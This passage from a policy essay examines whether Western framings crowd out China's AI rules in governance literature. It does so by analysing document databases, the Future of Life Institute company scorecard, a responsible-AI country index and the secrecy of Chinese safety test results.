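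Later surveys are broader. The Brazilian Igarapé Institute's *Governance Gaps* (2025) lists 734 AI policy documents from 2011 to 2024, including laws, strategies, recommendations and companies' own principles. The Global South, in which the institute includes China, increased its share of each year's new documents from 20% in 2017 to 38% in 2024. China has 27 documents, close to Germany's 33 and France's 28. China's Interim Measures were one of only three comprehensive AI laws the institute found in force by January 2025, along with the EU's AI Act and a law in Peru.

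Britain has 50 documents in the same database, nearly twice as many as China, although China is a much stronger AI power and Britain has no comprehensive AI law. Crowding out could explain the gap, but so could the way the database counts documents. It counts one company's statement of principles as one document, and does the same for the Interim Measures, which can keep a chatbot off the market. Only 24 of the 734 entries are laws or binding agreements. A country with many think tanks, companies and agencies that publish advice will therefore have more entries than one that regulates through a few orders.

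Books show the gap more clearly. The volume that Chesterman reviewed, by the legal scholar Matthijs Maas, has more than 3,000 footnotes but only those few pages on China. Maas completed the doctoral thesis behind the book in 2021, two years before China issued its rules for chatbots, but he updated the book to cover the years after ChatGPT, when those rules were in force and available in translation. A few pages is very little for a country that has written binding rules and proposed its own international institutions, even if a domestic filing procedure is not obviously relevant to a book on global governance.

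Critics of Western dominance sometimes overlook non-Western oversight too. In their survey of Asian rules, Okolo and Raji give China's official measures one paragraph, which names the Interim Measures but does not mention that companies must file. They do mention licensing in a Kenyan bill and a Mexican bill that would require a regulator to approve AI systems before use, both of which rarely feature in debates about China. Okolo and Raji are not defending Western framings, so their short treatment of Chinese rules suggests that writers leave out filing for other reasons, such as the difficulty of finding out how it works. One could reply that critics absorb the dominant framing too, but the crowding-out claim cannot be tested if every omission counts as evidence for it.

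Like the Cambridge study of four international bodies, Cai and Guan (2026) object that the usual story of a contest between the United States, the EU and China leaves out developing countries. By their account in *The Differentiated Global South*, a report from Fudan University in Shanghai, China is part of the dominant framing, and most of the countries outside it do not regulate as China does.

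### How a company scorecard treats Chinese law

Scorecards allow a more exact test because they put numbers on what their makers value. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades nine companies, including the Chinese developers Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek. Staff at the institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology, collect evidence on 37 indicators in six domains. Seven experts, including the head of an AI safety institute in Beijing, then grade each company in the domains they know, and may weigh the indicators as they see fit. The institute converts the grades to points, from 4 for an A to 0 for an F, and averages them within each domain and then across the six domains.

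Half of the ten indicators on information sharing concern voluntary cooperation: reporting to the G7's Hiroshima process, signing the EU's code of practice, joining the commitments that companies made at the Seoul summit, answering the institute's survey, and endorsing a 2025 statement against building superintelligence before scientists agree that it is safe. No indicator measures whether a company has passed a compulsory government check, though the indicators on outside testing and incident reporting could cover parts of such a check.

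The grading sheets summarise the relevant Chinese laws, standards and drafts as background for graders, and note that companies treat the recommended filing standard as close to compulsory. This is a serious attempt to avoid judging Chinese companies by American habits, but the sheets do not specify how many points compliance should earn.

In July 2026 Anthropic came first with 2.66 points, followed by OpenAI with 2.28, Google DeepMind with 2.01 and Meta with 1.32. Two Chinese companies, Z.ai (0.88) and Alibaba Cloud (0.87), came next, ahead of Elon Musk's American company xAI (0.65), DeepSeek (0.47) and the French company Mistral (0.33).

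The Future of Life Institute says that the ratings of all three Chinese companies largely reflect China's regulatory environment rather than "independent safety leadership". Graders apparently gave credit for the law, but they also criticised the companies for deferring to the government. One called this strategy for highly advanced AI "complete passivity". This criticism treats companies' own initiative as the central remedy. The index's own findings give reason to question that framing. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped earlier promises to pause development on their own if their models became too dangerous, and a company can drop a promise more easily than a legal duty.

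If the index gave more credit to Chinese law, each full letter Z.ai gained in a domain would add one point to that domain's score and one-sixth of a point to its overall score. Its domain grades are F for risk assessment, C- for current harms, D- for safety frameworks, F for existential safety, F for governance and D for information sharing. Converting these letters back into points gives an average of 0.57, which is below the published 0.88 because the institute rounds down to the nearest letter and a domain graded F can have a score above zero. The calculations below therefore start from 0.88.

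| Change to Z.ai's grades | Overall score | Rank among nine |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.88 | 5th |
| Filing added as an eleventh, equally weighted indicator on information sharing, with an A | about 0.92 | 5th |
| One letter more on information sharing | 1.05 | 5th |
| One letter more on risk assessment, safety frameworks and information sharing | 1.38 | 4th |
| One letter more in all six domains | 1.88 | 4th |

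Counting filing as one more indicator beside the pledges would make little difference. Z.ai's grades would have to rise by a full letter in three domains for it to pass Meta, and it would still trail Google DeepMind even if its grades rose by a full letter in all six.

The three-letter case is also too generous. The risk assessment domain concerns dangerous abilities, such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks. The filing standard does not test for these, and the graders correctly note that no binding national rule in China does. Z.ai's filed chatbot may have answered thousands of questions about subversion and discrimination, but those answers are not evidence about weapons. Incident reporting is a better candidate for extra credit, because Chinese providers must report incidents to the authorities. A fair correction is probably between 0.92 and 1.05, minus whatever the graders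 have already added for the law, which leaves Z.ai in fifth place.

The criteria favour what leading American companies already do, such as publishing a safety framework, paying outsiders to find flaws and protecting whistleblowers. For whistleblowing, the institute takes its standards from an international norm, business guidelines and an EU directive, and gives zero where it finds no information. Z.ai and DeepSeek scored 0 out of 10, and Alibaba scored 0.5. But Mistral also scored 0.5 and xAI only 1, so the criterion separates companies that publish their policies from those that do not, wherever they are based.

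### How a country scorecard treats Chinese law

The Global Index on Responsible AI, which rates governments, gives a less favourable result for state oversight. The Global Center on AI Governance, a South African think tank, built it with 135 local experts, one for each country. Some of the funding came from Canada and Britain. According to African Wireless Communications' *AI is advancing faster than governments can protect people* (2026), the index measures public policy, civil society engagement and general conditions such as institutional capacity.

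| Country | Score out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Norway | 74.66 |
| Brazil | 63.30 |
| Chile | 61.91 |
| United States | 53.34 |
| Kyrgyzstan | 51.64 |
| South Korea | 47.69 |
| Nigeria | 45.93 |
| China | 43.58 |
| Average of 135 countries | about 35 |

The index favours governments that write about rights, whether or not their rules are in force. It does not simply favour the West, since Brazil and Chile ranked above the United States while their main AI laws were still bills. Nigeria, whose AI bill was also a draft, ranked above China, which had required companies to check chatbots before launch since 2023. If Western framings crowd out other models, this comparison should show it, and China does rank lower than its binding rules alone would suggest.

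The index records whether a rule is binding and whether officials carry it out. It classifies 78% of the relevant rules in the Global South as non-binding, against 42% in the Global North. African Wireless Communications does not report how many more points a law earns than a strategy. The United States has no comprehensive federal AI law but scored almost ten points more than China, so whether rules are binding cannot be the main factor in the total score.

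Part of this result is justified. The index asks whether citizens can see how their own government uses AI, and only 18% of countries require officials to disclose this. China's registry covers what companies offer, not how the government uses AI. Researchers also collected evidence of misuse by governments and of participation by independent groups, where a one-party state's low scores will be accurate. The index draws its indicators partly from UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics, which the organisation's members, including China, adopted in 2021. China is therefore partly judged by a text it endorsed, though the other main source, the OECD principles, comes from a mostly rich group of countries that China has not joined.

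It is reasonable for a human rights index to score countries on rights, but readers are mistaken if they treat China's score of 43.58 as a measure of how strictly it regulates AI companies. The index was not designed to measure that, and neither was any other index of similar scope.

### Agendas

The 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report concentrates on criminal misuse, manipulation, cyberattacks, weapons, malfunctions, loss of control, and effects on work and human autonomy. The previous edition also had a section on the gap between countries in AI research, which the 2026 edition dropped when it narrowed its scope to risks emerging from the most advanced AI.

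Cai and Guan write that governments in the Global South tend to be most concerned with early warnings for farmers, public health, access to education and digital identity, rather than the catastrophic risks of the most advanced models. The African Union's strategy, as Okolo and Raji describe it, sorts risks into four groups. One is environmental damage, such as electronic waste and data centres' water use, on a continent that foreign mining and oil companies have long polluted. The others are faults in AI systems, including bias; structural harms, such as unemployment and unequal access; and threats to African values, including the loss of indigenous knowledge.

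These concerns do appear in international documents, including the UN panel's report and the texts in the Cambridge study, and before the Geneva Dialogue, governments ranked capacity-building first. Reports written for people who fear catastrophe leave these subjects out, but other forums discuss them, often with more governments in the audience.

Governments that complain about a narrow international agenda often have no rules of their own on the subjects it leaves out. Only 27% of countries in the responsible AI index have any framework on AI's environmental effects, and 35% have one on cultural and linguistic diversity.

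For state oversight, a sharper test of crowding out is whether reports omit Chinese rules on subjects those rules cover. China requires labels on AI-generated images and regulates chatbots that act as companions, and other countries are now debating both. The best documented omission comes from a US Senate hearing on election deepfakes. The witness who warned against the Chinese model named no Chinese rule in the passage Leach quotes, although China's rules on synthetic media were published and available in translation. This is close to what we would expect if Western framings crowd out other models, but it is only one hearing. Nobody has counted how often such discussions cite the EU's labelling rules compared with China's.

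### Computing power and money

Cai and Guan attribute the Global South's weak position mainly to a lack of resources. A government without data centres, engineers or investment has fewer choices about how to regulate AI, whatever its political values. Private investors put $285.9 billion into AI in the United States in 2025, out of $344.7 billion worldwide. China received $12.4 billion and Britain $5.9 billion. Africa has about 260 data centres, compared with more than 4,400 in the United States.

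Some of these figures exaggerate China's weakness. The investment total leaves out state money, which matters more in China than in America. The count of data centres ignores their size and puts China, with about 369, behind Germany. By the UN panel's measure of the largest computing clusters, China is clearly second in the world.

Power also explains how countries with large AI companies can turn those companies' safety practices and testing methods into norms that others follow. The company scorecard gives credit for published safety frameworks largely because American developers made them common. A Kenyan regulator has no equivalent domestic practice to offer. Under the definition of crowding out, this is an effect of power, so it does not support the claim that Western framings crowd out other models.

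Japan, which is rich, belongs to all seven international AI governance initiatives in the UN's count, while China, which is powerful, belongs to two. Ghana and Cameroon were left to observe a treaty after its adoption. Cai and Guan write that developing countries have the most say in bodies whose decisions are least binding, such as the General Assembly, and the least influence over technical standards, export controls and bilateral deals. Chesterman goes further and argues that a few companies hold much of the power. He notes that in the UN's 2024 Global Digital Compact, governments committed to bring their own legislation into line with international law but only "called on" technology companies to respect human rights.

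Power explains much less about China's place in books and scorecards. China has far more computing power than Britain or Nigeria, yet it has fewer documents than Britain in one database and a lower score than Nigeria in one index.

Although Cai and Guan work at a Chinese university and presented their report at China's main AI conference, they mostly do not blame Western framings for the neglect of Chinese rules. They find that developing countries combine whatever is useful, such as a data protection law modelled on Europe's, American cloud services, Chinese infrastructure and UNESCO's ethical principles. They also count China among the powers whose rules and technology put pressure on others.

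### Language and secrecy

Chinese regulators publish the names of services that pass, but not the test results. Reviewers who compile a scorecard from public evidence will therefore find little, even if a company has tested its chatbot thoroughly.

China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) reports on a count by SemiAnalysis, a California research firm. The firm reviewed 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies released between 2021 and mid-September 2026. It found published safety results for 31 of them, only nine of which had results available by launch. The companies may have run more tests in private.

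According to the news site Arab48, researchers accepted a result only if it gave a number or a substantive finding on harmful output, attempts to bypass safeguards, privacy, refusals or dangerous abilities. They did not count general statements about safe training, and they did not apply a result for one model to larger or smaller versions of it. SemiAnalysis warned against ranking the companies by these figures because the companies name and count their model versions differently.

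Many of the 857 releases did not need a filing, including research models that never became public services. For those that did, officials presumably hold test results that the public never sees. A Western company that wants to persuade customers and critics publishes its tests, while a Chinese company mainly has to persuade the regulator. An index built on public documents will therefore give the Chinese company a low grade, which may be fair, since outsiders can't check what the officials accepted.

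Secrecy fits the evidence on sources and company scores better than crowding out does. If secrecy is the cause, detailed accounts of filing should be rare even among sympathetic writers, as they are in the literature, and opaque Western companies should also score badly, as Mistral did. Language is a weaker explanation than it was in 2019, because the main Chinese rules have been translated into English and anyone can run the rest through a language model. Translation cannot supply the record of a provincial office's tests, because the office never publishes one.

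### Absence by choice

Some countries and companies are absent from these debates because they chose not to take part. China declined to sign the ministers' statement in Seoul, and its UN resolution on capacity-building included no system for testing AI. If China's own diplomats do not promote its filing procedure, Western framings are unlikely to be the main reason others do not discuss it. The diplomats may have judged that nobody would listen, which would be an indirect form of crowding out, but no published record of their reasoning shows this.

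Companies also choose whether to take part. Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek did not answer the Future of Life Institute's survey, and neither did Mistral or xAI. Z.ai answered but skipped the part about whistleblowers. Not answering lowers a company's score, but a company that cares more about the Chinese regulator than about a foreign scorecard may reasonably accept that.

Other governments have built their own forums. Rwanda hosted an African summit in April 2025 at which 49 of the African Union's 55 members endorsed a declaration on AI, alongside a proposed $60 billion fund. Latin American ministers met in Santiago in 2023 and in Montevideo a year later, and aligned their work with UNESCO's recommendation. These countries' choice of a UN text on rights over a Chinese one on official checks is evidence of their own preferences.

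Poorer countries' behaviour is harder to explain as a choice, because a ministry with a handful of technical staff cannot follow ten negotiations at once. Cai and Guan call such decisions constrained. The countries that would gain most from pooling their efforts are also the least able to organise it.

### Objections to censorship

Many people know about the Chinese model and reject it on its merits. A government that values free speech, for example, has a reason not to copy a test in which criticism of the ruling party lowers the score. This accounts for part of China's low rating on the responsible AI index.

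A principled objection to content control cannot explain why Vietnam, which censors political speech itself, based its AI law largely on European and Korean texts. Vietnam more likely drew on European law because it offers a ready template. Cai and Guan note that countries seeking access to the European market or European development money tend to adopt EU-style rules. The pull of a large market is again a form of power.

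The objection also applies to only some of China's rules. Labels on synthetic images, reminders to take a break from a companion chatbot and a duty to report large data leaks need not involve censorship, so someone who rejected only the political tests could still study them. If a senator loses interest in labelling because it is described as part of "the Chinese model", the senator is applying the objection too broadly, and crowding out is a fair description.

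Such cases probably exist, and the deepfake hearing may be one. To find out how common they are, a researcher could study debates on subjects where China and a Western government have similar rules, such as labelling. The researcher could compare how often speakers cite each country's rules and how accurately they describe them, then check whether the gap remains in discussions unrelated to political speech.
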